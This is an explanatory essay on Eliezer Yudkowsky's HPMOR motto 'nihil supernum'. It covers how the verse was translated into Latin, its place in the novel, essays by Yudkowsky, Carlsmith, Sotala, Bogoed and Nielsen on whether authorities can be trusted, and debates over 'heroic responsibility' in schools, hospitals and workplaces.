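# "Nihil supernum": Eliezer Yudkowsky's motto that no higher authority will save us

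## What does "nihil supernum" mean, and where does it come from?

"Nihil supernum" is Latin for "nothing above". The phrase ends a four-line verse in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a novel serialised online from 2010 to 2015. It has since become shorthand for the view that no god, parent or institution guarantees a good outcome, so whoever sees a problem must take responsibility for it. Admirers take the phrase as a call to act, while critics think it has done damage, particularly among people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence.

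Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who works on AI and decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. He is best known for warning that machines much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. During the novel's early years, he was a research fellow and director at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason well. The readers and writers who gathered around the forum and his essays are usually called the rationalist community. Many of them read HPMOR chapter by chapter as it appeared and argued over it on the forum.

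The novel is fan fiction that retells J. K. Rowling's books with one large change. In Rowling's version, the dark wizard Voldemort kills Harry Potter's parents, and Harry grows up unloved in the house of his aunt Petunia. In Yudkowsky's, Petunia married a scientist, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts, the school of magic, at eleven, knowing a lot of physics and in the habit of testing things. Albus Dumbledore is the headmaster and Hermione Granger is Harry's closest friend. Yudkowsky cautions at the front of the book that the characters' views may not be his, and that not everything his hero does is a lesson in wisdom. A line from the book is therefore weak evidence of what he believes. The essay "Beyond the Reach of God" is better evidence, because in it he argued for part of the same outlook under his own name.

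The verse appears in chapter 75, at the end of a long episode about school bullies. In *Chapter 71*, Hermione and seven other first-year girls search the corridors for bullies to fight. In chapter 75, Harry tells Hermione that reporting the danger to a teacher does not finish her job. He calls this standard "heroic responsibility" in a speech that LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* reproduces. Chapter 75 was online by 9 September 2011, when *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9* (2011) listed chapter 77 as the newest.

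### How the Latin came about

Yudkowsky wrote the verse in English first. In a LessWrong post headed *REQ*, for "request", he asked for a translation into "non-wrong Latin" of four lines whose original was "supposed to be circa 1200". A reader who asked why it had to be Latin was told that scholars in thirteenth-century England wrote in Latin, and that wizards, whose spells are in mangled Latin, presumably did too.

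| Yudkowsky's English | The finished Latin | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| No rescuer hath the rescuer. | Non est salvatori salvator, | There is not, for the rescuer, a rescuer, |
| No Lord hath the champion, | neque defensori dominus, | nor, for the defender, a lord, |
| no mother and no father, | nec pater nec mater, | neither father nor mother, |
| only nothingness above. | nihil supernum. | nothing on high. |

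The basic structure of the Latin came from a reader called Jem, who registered on the forum to help. Jem's first draft already used the verse's main construction, the dative of possession. Latin can express having something without a verb for "have", by putting the owner in the dative case and saying that the thing exists "to" or "for" that person. For example, *est mihi liber*, literally "there is for me a book", means "I have a book". So *non est salvatori salvator* means that the rescuer has no rescuer. Jem thought the construction suited a kind of having that was not physical.

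The Latin also settles an ambiguity in the English. A reader later objected that "No Lord hath the champion" ought to mean that no lord has a champion, which is the natural reading in modern word order, and that the Latin had reversed the relation. Another participant answered that Yudkowsky was imitating old English, where the object can come first, and that the poem only makes sense if the champion has no lord. A champion takes on responsibility, a lord is someone above him, and the rest of the verse lists what the champion lacks. This answer is convincing, because on the other reading the poem would start with people who have no protector and then turn, for one line, to lords who have no one to fight for them.

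Jem first translated "champion" as *victori*, "for the winner", then saw from another reader's version that an English champion can also be somebody who fights for a cause or a person, and changed it to *defensori*, "for the defender". The change matters to the motto because a defender without a lord has people to protect and nobody to call on, whereas a winner without a lord is merely independent. For "saviour" in the first line, Yudkowsky considered the Greek loanword *soter*, but readers persuaded him to return to *salvator*. They told him that both words have Christian associations and that those of *soter* are stronger; one said that medieval scholars had used it only for Christ. Even *salvator* suggests a saviour who has no saviour, an association that the English "rescuer" lacks.

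Most of the trouble was with the last line. Jem's draft had *modo nihilitas supera*, a fairly literal translation of "only nothingness above", and Jem disliked the English as much as the Latin. "Only" suggests that something is there, and nobody says a carton has only zero eggs left. Another reader defended the phrase, arguing that "nothingness" means more than "nothing" because it describes finding nothing where one expected something, as when a person shouts for an echo and hears only silence. Yudkowsky was willing to change the English and asked what would sound right in Latin. Jem suggested several options, including "nothing above that cares" and "nothing above but stars". These led to the shorter *nihilitas superna*, which Jem approved, and then to a final proposal, *nihil supernum*.

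Jem confirmed that *nihil supernum* was grammatical, though perhaps too short to fit well with the lines before it. The ending changes from *superna* to *supernum* because *nihilitas* is feminine and *nihil* is neuter. The shorter form also avoided an unwanted meaning. A reader with a dictionary of medieval Latin found that writers of the period used *nihilitas* for humility before God, in the sense of "I am nothing before you", which would have conflicted with the poem's message that there is nobody to kneel to.

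The same reader pointed out that *supernus* describes something high up in the heavens, not something higher than a particular person, for which the reader suggested *insuper*. Jem agreed but thought the word fitted anyway, having taken the English line to be about looking up at the sky, where the gods should be, and finding that they are not there.

If that is right, the usual gloss, "no higher authority", claims more than the two Latin words, which strictly mean only that there is nothing in heaven. A person can believe that and still have a manager, a government and a mother to turn to. The second and third lines of the verse do mention lords and parents, but they deny them only to one person, the champion. The champion is a rescuer, who presumably rescues people but has nobody higher up to turn to. "No higher authority will save us" replaces the rescuer with "us", and so applies to everybody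 what the verse says about one lonely role. Readers are free to use the motto that way, and the verse's place in a quarrel about what Hermione owes her friends invites it, but the wider meaning comes from the story and from later use, not from the Latin alone.

### The graveyard and the letters

The plot tests the motto twice near the end, with opposite results. At the close of chapter 113, Harry stands naked in a graveyard with only his wand, facing thirty-six of Voldemort's followers and Voldemort himself, newly returned to full strength. Yudkowsky stopped the story there at the end of February 2015 and posted a notice giving readers sixty hours to work out how Harry could escape immediate death. If anyone posted a workable answer, the novel would continue to chapter 121; if not, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending". Harry had to succeed by his own efforts. "The cavalry is not coming,"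 Yudkowsky wrote, since everyone who might have wanted to help believed Harry was watching Quidditch. Nor could Harry discover new powers in the next minute or talk Voldemort into being good.

Readers of adventure stories can normally assume, as the characters cannot, that the author wants the hero to live. Yudkowsky conspicuously withdrew that assurance. His readers sent in many solutions, and in the next chapter Harry kept Voldemort talking while using magic to spin a thread, too fine to see, from the tip of his wand. He looped it around the neck of every one of Voldemort's followers, turned it into carbon nanotubes and pulled it tight.

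Fans of the motto seldom mention the notice's postscript, which addressed readers who had examinations of their own. Yudkowsky granted that the bystander effect, the tendency of each person in a crowd to leave a problem to the others, is real. But he reasoned that so many people were already working on the puzzle that losing the busy ones would hardly change the odds. He asked anyone who could not spare the time to stay out, so in this case, at least, he did not think that seeing a problem made a person responsible for it.

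So far the graveyard supports the verse, but the letters in *Chapter 119* complicate it. Dumbledore has left Harry two of them, one to be opened if Dumbledore falls and the other only after Voldemort's defeat. In the first, he hands the fight over to Harry and tells him that nobody else can now oppose Voldemort as an equal. In the second, he confesses that years before, when the war was going badly, he listened to every prophecy on record and learned that the world was doomed, with Harry among those foretold to destroy it. The wording left a gap only in Harry's case, since the seers had said that he would end the world but not that he would end life. Dumbledore staked everything on that gap and set about arranging the conditions that the prophecies described. He made sure that Voldemort heard the prophecy that led him to kill Harry's parents. He wrote a hint in a schoolbook belonging to Harry's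 mother, which eventually led to Harry growing up with an aunt who loved him. He crept into Harry's bedroom to give him a potion that lengthened his daily cycle by two hours, and when Harry was six, he smashed a rock on the boy's windowsill, for reasons Dumbledore himself never understood.

So Dumbledore, who stood above Harry, had been steering events all along, and rather well. Harry himself comes to think that Dumbledore was "the only sane person, in all of this, all along". The first line of the verse, which says that a rescuer has no rescuer, is even literally false of Harry. Voldemort had taken him hostage just before the graveyard scene, and Dumbledore gave himself up to save Harry.

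Dumbledore, the best-informed person in the story, cannot guarantee that the world will be saved. He has found no prophecy of how it might be saved, describes the gaps in the other prophecies as "ever so slight", and has carried out much of his plan without knowing what it was for. He is gone by the time Harry needs him in the graveyard, and he has arranged for the prophecies to be destroyed when he goes.

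The same chapter has an example of officials who did much worse. Amelia Bones, the head of magical law enforcement, reports that her people have found Sirius Black's corpse among Voldemort's dead followers, yet the guards at the wizards' prison say he is still in his cell. Harry works out that the prisoner is a shape-changer whom Black had magically forced to take on his appearance. The authorities locked the man up without a trial more than ten years ago, and his guards ignored his screams that they had the wrong person, because prisoners there will say anything to get out. Bones is neither stupid nor corrupt, and she is horrified when she understands. At the time, she had thought she was taking advantage of a distracted political opponent.

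### Three claims in one motto

The slogan doesn't easily cover both Dumbledore and Bones because it contains three separate claims. Most disputes about it are between people who accept one of these claims and reject another.

The claim of no guarantee is that nothing in the universe rules out the worst outcomes. This claim is the closest to the Latin, and Dumbledore's success doesn't refute it, because his gamble could have failed. The claim about authorities is that the people and institutions in charge cannot be relied on to prevent disaster. This is a matter of degree and may vary between institutions. Bones's department failed an innocent man for a decade, while Dumbledore did about as well as anybody could have. The claim about responsibility is that whoever sees the problem must therefore treat solving it as their own job.

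The argument is weakest at the "therefore", where it moves from two claims about how things are to a third about what a person owes. That step needs another premise, such as that the person who noticed the problem can do something useful about it, or that the work won't get done if they leave it to others. Yudkowsky's postscript to the busy students shows how easily such a premise can fail, even where nobody has promised a happy ending.

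A night nurse might fully accept the claim that there is no guarantee but reject the claim about responsibility. She does not believe that God or fate looks after her patients. She has seen children die for no reason, and she knows that doctors make mistakes. At the end of her shift, she tells the day nurse everything that matters about each patient, then goes home and sleeps. She thinks patients are safer when tired nurses hand over their work than when every nurse believes that each life depends on her alone.

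## Why believe that nothing above will save us?

Yudkowsky had to argue himself into believing that nothing guarantees a good outcome. *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) describes a thought experiment that he says he invented to smash his own optimism. He had stopped believing in God long before, but part of him had gone on assuming that everything would be all right in the end, and he thought this had led him badly astray.

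### A world with no God in the rules

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and could remember having a higher authority to appeal to. Nobody expected God to grant every request, such as fetching lemonade from the refrigerator. But as a child, Yudkowsky took it for granted that God would step in if something was horrible enough, just as parents who want a self-reliant toddler still won't let the toddler be run over by a car. People could argue about where God drew the line, but for Yudkowsky the clearest case of something beyond it was the complete annihilation of a mind.

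He used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to picture a world without that line. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A cell's next state depends only on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A cell with three live neighbours will be alive, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell will be dead. Mathematicians have proved that patterns on the grid can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Yudkowsky inferred that a large enough grid could contain beings who think and suffer.

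Suppose somebody runs such a grid on a real computer and arranges for its inhabitants to be tortured. If God exists and is watching, he can alter the transistors. So Yudkowsky asked instead what follows mathematically from a certain starting grid and these rules. Not even God can change the answer to that, unless he can do what is logically impossible.

In the world that the answer describes, people catch diseases because viruses happened to evolve, and the suffering teaches them nothing. Someone like Genghis Khan can murder a million people and live more happily than most. His victims call for help, but whether anyone comes depends on which cells are alive, under rules that count neighbours and take no account of innocence. Yudkowsky suggested that this world resembles our own, asking whether it was "starting to sound familiar".

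That question moves the argument from the imaginary world to the real one, but the grid doesn't prove that our universe has no God. Yudkowsky put the two worlds side by side and relied on readers to recognize which one looks like the world where the Nazi atrocities happened. Some believers would reject an earlier step of the argument. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the original discussion, noted that many theists deny that a computation could be conscious.

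Another commenter, who shared Yudkowsky's general outlook, doubted that the simplicity of the rules proved anything. This objection has some merit, since the rules of Life don't mention gliders, the small patterns that crawl diagonally across the grid, yet gliders often appear. Protection for the innocent might likewise arise from laws that don't mention it. Someone in the thread replied that any such protection would then belong to people and societies, not to the underlying physics. This seems right, and it leaves open how well the protections people have made for one another work.

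### Secular guarantees

Yudkowsky was writing mainly for people who no longer believed in God. He thought many atheists still reasoned as if certain things were not allowed. They may trust democracy, technology, or "positive-sum games", dealings such as trade that can leave everybody better off. They admit that bad things happen, but not that the thing they trust could lead to a real catastrophe without some compensating benefit. They may believe, for example, that modern liberal democracies would never legalise torture, or that technology has done so much good that no single invention could outweigh it. Yudkowsky himself had once believed that human extinction was not allowed. He replied to all of these beliefs by asking who prevents the catastrophe. He wrote that a person who can't imagine even one lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens isn't "ready to argue probabilities".

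Yudkowsky's historical example was the conception of Adolf Hitler. If it had happened an hour earlier, a different sperm would probably have fertilised the egg. People tend to feel that the Second World War would have happened anyway, because so many deaths should not depend on something so small. Yudkowsky thought this was unreasonable because, from what he had read, Hitler's personality had driven most of what happened, often against the advice of his generals.

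Commenters disputed the history. One pointed out that John Maynard Keynes had warned in 1919, when Hitler was still unknown, that the Treaty of Versailles was preparing another war. Perhaps some war was likely, even if that particular one was not. Another participant noted that some everyday outcomes hardly depend on chance, such as a hungry person accepting a hamburger, which nearly always happens. Physics has no rule that big effects need big causes, but some effects are still hard to avoid, and only the details of each case show which ones.

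A commenter named Robin agreed that very bad things can happen for little reason, but wanted "positive arguments" before giving any particular disaster a large probability. Yudkowsky answered "fair enough", but added that no amount of argument would move somebody who was sure that things would turn out fine. He was right to concede the point, because his thought experiment removes only one bad reason for ignoring a danger. Each danger still needs its own supporting argument.

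The essay does offer some hope. People can't change the laws of physics, but they might "build some guardrails and put down some padding". Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, for which a challenge that kills at the first mistake would be an ordinary problem. Under its protection, children might still burn a finger but would never be run over. But he wrote that "building an adult is itself an adult challenge". The people who build the protector have to work without one, and nothing guarantees that the task is within their abilities.

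He did not claim that understanding this would be enough. A twelfth-century peasant who understood it perfectly could still do nothing to escape annihilation. He warned that readers who assume a sufficiently rational person must be able to find a way out have put their trust in rationality instead.

### Where the mistrust comes from

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, quotes the verse and asks what it adds to ordinary atheism. He uses "shallow atheism" for the view that there is no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, and "deep atheism" for a mistrust that extends to nature, intelligence as such, and whatever else people lean on as believers lean on God. For Yudkowsky, this includes parents, admired teachers, the traditions of science and the rationalist community itself. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that losing faith in his religious parents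 "broke my core emotional trust in the sanity of the people around me". Yudkowsky added that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until this trust is broken.

Part of the attitude behind the motto is openness to any truth, however bad. People who want to see things as they are can't rule out a possibility because it would be too horrible. Carlsmith remembers going to a rationalist winter solstice gathering soon after Donald Trump's election, when much felt bleak, and being grateful that the speakers offered no comfort they lacked evidence for. They said that it might not be OK and that they didn't know. He accepts this openness more or less completely, but it doesn't require pessimism. An open-minded person could look around, find sane parents and a competent civilisation, and conclude with 99.3% confidence that all would be well.

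Yudkowsky looked for a higher authority that would save us and found none, so much of the disagreement is about evidence. Carlsmith mostly agrees with him about nature. He thinks Yudkowsky's most powerful writing is about death, above all the essay on his brother Yehuda, who died at nineteen. He is less persuaded by Yudkowsky's views on which human institutions are competent and how confident one can be about that. The usual examples of incompetence are the US Food and Drug Administration, housing policy and the government's response to Covid. Carlsmith suspects that many rationalists lost their trust in society because they thought it was making excuses for death instead of working on anti-ageing research or cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Anyone who thinks cryonics is hopeless will find that a much weaker reason for distrust.

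Carlsmith also finds an argument about priors, the probabilities a person starts with before looking at the evidence. If a million people might have committed a murder, a detective needs a lot of evidence just to single out one suspect. Yudkowsky sees goodness as similarly specific, so we shouldn't expect it to arise by chance, just as we shouldn't expect shaking a box of sand to produce a sandcastle. If no benevolent mind made the world, the natural starting guess is that any given part of it is indifferent, and anyone who says it is good needs to give evidence.

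This argument is ingenious but weaker than it seems. As Carlsmith notes, the starting guess depends on what one values. Somebody who cares only about the absence of suffering should expect a box of sand to be fine. Evidence can also overwhelm a prior very quickly. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but people easily know that they own one. One might add that hospitals and courts are much more like cars than like shaken sand, because people designed them for a purpose and have kept repairing them. They may still work badly, but we can't estimate how badly from the prior about sand.

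The argument is stronger when applied to intelligence, because nobody can assume that an intelligent mind will be kind. On Yudkowsky's view, as Carlsmith explains it, intelligence helps a mind get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants. Some philosophers disagree. They believe that any good enough reasoner would discover moral truths, as it would discover mathematics, so a clever machine might become good simply by thinking. Carlsmith is inclined to doubt that such truths exist, and he points out that many who believe in them accept that a machine might know what is good and not care. If so, the "adult" in Yudkowsky's essay could have any level of intelligence and still not protect anyone.

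### When checking pays

Even a good reason to doubt an authority doesn't show that the authority is worth monitoring. Carlsmith credits this objection to Kaj Sotala's *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*. Sotala was answering people who said that one should never feel safe because something bad could always happen. He replied that, by the same logic, one should never feel unsafe because something good could always happen.

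His main comparison is with the US military, which has standard levels of readiness. At the highest, soldiers sit in their vehicles with weapons manned and engines running, ready to move at once. At the lowest, one soldier in each platoon minds the radio and the turret weapons, and the unit has an hour to get going. Any unit might get a sudden call, even one based at home, but commanders don't keep them all on full alert because the soldiers would tire, the engines would burn fuel and other work would go undone. Full alert makes sense only when an emergency is likely enough to justify these drawbacks.

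Sotala also argues that being on edge helps only with certain threats. It might save someone who is being followed by a stranger at night, but it does nothing about a dangerous AI that someone may build in the next decade or so, since there is nowhere to run and the people working on the problem need to rest and think clearly.

All this is about a state of alarm, but a calm person can also double-check what an expert says. Carlsmith's other objection applies to the calm person too. "Obviously, every parent is fallible," he writes. "But is the child less so?" He remarks that one way to have nobody above you is to put everybody else below. If a parent says something is safe, the child should ask whether checking is likely to produce a better answer.

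A little arithmetic, which is not Carlsmith's, shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the chance that the authority is wrong, *q* the chance that you would catch the error if you checked, *L* the loss that the error would cause and *c* the cost of checking. Then checking is worth it when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the authority is wrong 1% of the time, each error takes 1,000 hours to fix, and a check takes one hour. If you would catch one error in five, each check saves two hours on average. If you would catch only one in fifty, it saves twelve minutes, and the hour is better spent on something else, even though the authority is just as fallible. Checking breaks even when *q*, your chance of catching an error, is 10%.

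This calculation favors the checker because it leaves out false alarms. Suppose you wrongly overrule the authority in one out of every hundred cases where it is right, and each mistake also wastes 1,000 hours. False alarms then waste an average of 9.9 hours per check, which eliminates the gain even for the person who catches one error in five.

Yudkowsky's admirers could answer that he is worried about far larger losses. If *L* is a million hours, the person who catches only one error in fifty still saves 200 hours per check, before counting false alarms. For a loss like human extinction, even a small chance of helping could be worth a lot of effort. But *q* may not stay the same as the problem gets bigger. It was zero for the twelfth-century peasant, whose efforts would have saved nothing however large the loss.

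### Protectors nobody notices

People also often have no good way to estimate *p*, which the calculation needs. A reader of Sotala's post gave the example of insurance. Policyholders feel safe for years and find out only after a disaster whether the company will pay. An authority that has never faced a serious test may therefore look more reliable than it is.

Authorities can also look worse than they are. Bogoed (2026), in the LessWrong post *The World Keeps Getting Saved and You Don't Notice*, argues that people notice disasters but overlook the many others who work carefully to prevent them. The main example is the millennium bug, a fault that threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. It put banking and medical supplies at risk, and programmers spent, by Bogoed's estimate, many human lifetimes of working hours on repairs. Very little then went wrong, and people decided that the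 problem had been overblown. Bogoed sees the same mistake in those who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated because chatbots already refuse to give out bomb recipes, since they overlook the work that went into making chatbots refuse.

The hole in the ozone layer is another of Bogoed's examples. Many people stopped hearing about it because countries and companies were dealing with it. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) makes the same point about the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. The more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit they give it afterwards, because they don't notice the harm that was prevented, such as the skin cancers they would have had without the treaty.

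A commenter asked Bogoed how anyone can know that the millennium bug was not overblown. If a few unrepaired systems had failed badly, one could estimate what the repairs had achieved elsewhere. With no disasters, some of the effort may have been wasted. Bogoed called this a reasonable question and a harder one than the post had tried to answer, and did not claim the expertise to say whether the response had been the right size. The journalist Farhad Manjoo, interviewed for WNYC Studios' *The Last Worst Time*, thought that some of the alarm had been excessive but that the work had prevented real problems. He said nobody had gone back to find out whether the money was well spent.

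So the post gives a good reason to distrust a low opinion of institutions that is based on their famous failures, but it doesn't show that institutions deserve a high opinion. Bogoed also doesn't suggest that careful people will always be there, and warns that if the public decides the dangers were imaginary, it may stop paying for the work that averted them.

In *Notes on deep atheism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) agrees that the universe as a whole looks indifferent or even hostile, but is struck by how much safety people have built in it. He calls his position "optimistic cosmism". We can easily imagine universes that nobody inside them could understand or control. In ours, small physical systems such as human beings can work out how things behave and use that knowledge to make their surroundings safer. Immune systems, courts and armies provide a kind of ongoing protection, and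 several billion people can expect to eat enough, learn to read and live past seventy.

This is consistent with Yudkowsky, who hoped for guardrails and padding, but it corrects the impression that people with nothing above them must be in constant danger. A commenter on the 2008 essay wondered whether a world of cause and effect might be safer than one with a God. They reasoned that a God who grew bored could end everything in an instant, whereas Hitler had to build tanks first, which gave his enemies time to prepare.

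Nielsen is not sure that the safe places will last. He takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that technological progress may sooner or later produce an invention that destroys the civilisation that made it. If that is true, the ability to understand and control nature, which made the safe places possible, will also destroy them. Nielsen admits that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his usual optimism.

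None of these writers argues that we are guaranteed to be saved. In the final essay of his series, Carlsmith says that giving up trust in advance of the evidence "seems clearly right to me", and neither Nielsen's enclaves nor Bogoed's careful hands are guaranteed to hold. The claim that there is no guarantee stands, except for readers who believe in a God who would intervene. But the claim about authorities doesn't follow from it, and Yudkowsky's thought experiment can't establish it. A father deciding whether to trust the dose a paediatrician has prescribed needs to know how often this doctor gets doses wrong and whether he himself would notice, and he can't learn either from the Game of Life.

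## What does the motto ask a person to do?

Harry and Hermione agree that they should protect the other girls at Hogwarts from bullies, but they argue about how much Hermione has to do. She says she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and letting her take care of it. Harry answers that this is only what somebody playing the role of a responsible girl would do. If their classmate Hannah gets beaten up anyway, it doesn't help her that Hermione told a teacher.

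Harry calls his own standard "heroic responsibility". LessWrong defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of that responsibility to others. By this standard, Hermione's job lasts until the girls are safe for good. Harry rejects in advance the excuses that she followed the school rules, that somebody else was in charge, and that she tried her best.

It is easy to see why Harry rejects the excuses about rules and about who is in charge. Schools have rules and teachers partly to keep children safe, and Hermione can see for herself whether the children are safe. But trying one's best is a much better excuse, especially for anyone who believes the rest of the motto. If nothing guarantees a good outcome, Hermione could choose the best plan available and still fail, and by Harry's standard she would be at fault.

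### Whose fault is it?

Harry even says that whatever happens is "always your fault". In August 2012 Yudkowsky recommended a Reddit discussion of the speech, praising the replies but not the original post. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, which accompany an audio version of the chapter, quote a reply from a reader called PlacidPlatypus, who thought it mattered only that something had happened, not whose fault it was. The reader wrote that responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it", not to a fact about the past. On this view, people who say that something is not their responsibility mean that they won't do anything to make it turn out right.

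That last remark is unfair to the night nurse who hands over her patients and goes home. She is willing to do a lot for them, and she calls them the day nurse's responsibility so that both nurses know who will give the next dose. But the rest of the reply makes Harry's speech more reasonable. "I tried my best" may be a good answer when someone asks whether Hermione is to blame, but it is a poor answer when they ask what she will do now, with the bullies still in the corridors.

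The difference matters because people usually share the blame for an outcome. A commenter on LessWrong brought up the Shapley value, a mathematical way of dividing credit or blame. Each person's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the people involved could have joined. Suppose the bullying stops only if Hermione reports it and McGonagall acts on the report. If Hermione joins first, nothing changes until McGonagall does, so McGonagall gets all the credit. In the other order, Hermione gets it all, so on average they get half each. If the bullying continued and each of them thought it was entirely her fault, the blame would add up to 200%.

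The commenter concluded that heroic responsibility is inaccurate as a belief about one's share of the blame, but can still be useful as a way of acting when people would otherwise wait for one another. Another reader suggested that this works because people usually stop looking for solutions once they decide a problem isn't theirs. Someone who has decided in advance that every problem is theirs will keep looking, and may find a solution that others missed.

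Harry doesn't separate the two himself. A reader complained in 2012 that Harry is still judging his own behaviour and has only changed the standard so that any failure makes him "a bad boy".

### Three ways to deal with a bully

If Hermione tells McGonagall and then stops thinking about it, she fails Harry's standard, because she has treated the report as the end of her job.

A LessWrong commenter who disliked heroic responsibility suggested that Harry instead inform McGonagall, monitor the situation, and escalate if the bullying continued. McGonagall takes Harry seriously enough to act on what he tells her, and the bullies wouldn't know that they had to hide from him as well as from her. She could correct him if he had misread the situation, and if she cracked down on bullying, the effect would probably last long after he had left the school. Defenders of heroic responsibility replied that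 this plan was an excellent example of it. Harry's speech supports them, since he never objects to telling a teacher, only to thinking that the job is then done.

Hermione could also fight the bullies without involving any teachers. Harry's standard allows this but doesn't favour it. His aim is for the girls to be safe, whoever saves them. If reporting the bullies would protect the girls better, Hermione fails by his standard when she fights alone. One critic compared the would-be hero to a passenger who lands a plane in a storm without asking whether there is a pilot on board.

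So heroic responsibility is compatible with delegation. A commenter on Wentworth's post quoted Admiral Hyman Rickover, known as the father of the American nuclear navy, on responsibility: "You may delegate it, but it is still with you." Hermione can leave disciplining the bullies to McGonagall, but she is still responsible for how far she trusts McGonagall to do it. If McGonagall has dealt with every earlier complaint, Hermione might just ask Hannah a week later whether things are better. If McGonagall has ignored the last three, a fourth report is unlikely to be enough. How much Hermione should check depends on the same things as in any other case of trusting an authority.

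The commenter with the three-step plan doubted that people who fail to act lack a sense of responsibility. Their example was a man at Penn State University who came upon a football coach sexually abusing a child. In the commenter's account, the man told his superiors and did nothing more when nothing significant came of it. The commenter thought that any decent person would feel responsible in that position, but that this man had no sense of when the system might fail. The system usually has more information, better training and more resources than the person who notices a problem, so people learn to rely on it. Telling them that everything is their fault doesn't teach them to recognise the exceptions.

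The objection is strong, but a sense of responsibility can help people find out that the system has failed. Someone who expects to answer for the outcome has a reason to ask a month later what happened to the report.

### The nurse and the hospital

In October 2014 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, then a nurse, asked on LessWrong whether the idea suited someone in a job like hers. She had been looking after a 600-pound man in heart failure, with water backing up into his lungs. Drugs that might have cleared it could have destroyed his kidneys and hearing. Doctors would normally have put such a patient on a ventilator by about the third day, but this man would then have faced six months in hospital, so his doctor held off. Dixon-Luinenburg was with him for twelve hours a day, while the doctor saw him for five minutes. She hoped for an option nobody had considered, but couldn't find one. The man suffered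 for five days and ended up on the ventilator anyway.

She didn't think she knew the doctor's job better than the doctor did, and she could see good reasons for the delay. She also quoted the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on his time as an intern. A specialist who has never met the patient orders a scan. A technician runs it, barely knowing why, and produces a number. Another specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose and a nurse gives it. Each knows very little about what the others do, yet the patient gets better. Alexander had come to see himself as, at best, a well-functioning gear in a vast machine.

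Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that if average people in average jobs adopted heroic responsibility, they would all interfere with one another's work and 99% would quit within a year. She had made it one of her own values and expected that she would probably leave nursing. But she decided not to tell the other nurses on her unit about it, because she thought they would either conclude that she looked down on them or accept the idea and burn out.

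Several readers agreed that hospitals shouldn't rely on heroes. One wrote that staff must know who is responsible for what, and that endless second-guessing would paralyse a hospital. If everyone is responsible for everything, managers can't blame Alice for a mistake without also blaming Bob, who failed to notice it. Another said that a patient's health should never depend on one person choosing to be heroic, because a good health system works quietly and reliably.

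Defenders answered that somebody who took heroic responsibility for patients would want that sort of system and work to build it. One of them wrote that if interrupting the machine would do more harm than good, the heroic course is to "shut up and watch others make horrible mistakes". This is consistent, but it makes the idea much less useful as advice, because it becomes another name for consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results. A nurse wondering whether to question a dose already wants the best result, and she needs to know how often nurses are right about doses.

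One reader distinguished between handling an exception in a system that generally works and inventing a better system. Another added a third case, the heroics that keep a bad system going, which managers call "firefighting". A nurse who skips every break to cover for missing colleagues may be saving patients this week while making it easier for the hospital not to hire anyone.

### When it is nobody's job

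The idea looks better where nobody is responsible. In November 2025 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, wrote a LessWrong post explaining heroic responsibility to newcomers. He imagined owning a car dealership that has sold a car with a faulty part. The customer calls the sales department, which passes the problem to legal, which passes it to the garage. The garage can't find a replacement part and sends the problem back to legal, which tries finance, which tries the garage again. Since fixing the problem is nobody else's job, the owner has to do it. If whoever is meant to send out the dealership's ads doesn't, the owner has to get them to do it or find someone who will. If an outside agency is losing the ads in its bureaucracy, the owner has to chase them through it or get someone else to.

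Commenters objected that this was ordinary responsibility, since it is the owner's business and the owner's money. One suggested a better hero, a lowly intern in the legal department who notices the faulty part going round and round. The intern tells the department heads that somebody needs to decide who will deal with it. If they are too proud to take advice from an intern, the intern lets them think it was their idea or threatens to go to the chief executive.

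Most of the objections to the hospital example don't apply to the intern. Nobody with better training is already handling the problem, so the intern isn't in anyone's way, and the heroic act is only to get the right people to divide up the work. The same commenter gave the grander example of E. D. Morel, who worked for a British shipping company in the 1890s. He noticed that its ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber, worked out that people were being robbed at gunpoint, and made it his mission to stop it.

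Interns who try this may not be thanked. Another commenter warned that many business owners dislike employees who take charge, and that anyone who investigates why nothing gets fixed may uncover a crime and upset powerful people.

### The cost to the person

The evidence on how heroic responsibility affects people is personal testimony, and it is mixed. In the podcast notes, the writer says he learned the principle from his parents and began to doubt their religion partly because God plainly didn't live by it. He kept trying to live by it while watching the nightly news, and "it ended up damn near breaking me". He says this was one cause among many, including an inherited tendency to mental instability. He still considers heroic responsibility the ideal moral code, but thinks only gods could keep it.

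The critic with the three-step plan had an anxiety disorder, and estimated that 10 to 18% of adults have one. Such people already struggle not to blame themselves for things they can't control, so telling them that everything is their fault is useless or worse. But a defender who was also prone to anxiety had found that it was Hermione's attitude that would drive a person mad, because anyone who trusts institutions to fix things will be constantly disappointed. This defender had learned to use institutions without expecting much of them, and thought that taking on too much was itself irresponsible.

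Another man said the idea had been "immensely toxic" to him in a friendship. His friend was threatening suicide and telling him it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He escaped only by deciding that her life was hers to fix and that his staying hadn't been helping her anyway. Someone asked whether responsibility was still heroic if another person forced it on you. Perhaps not, but Harry allows no excuses, and a friend who feels guilty could easily conclude that being forced into responsibility is no excuse either.

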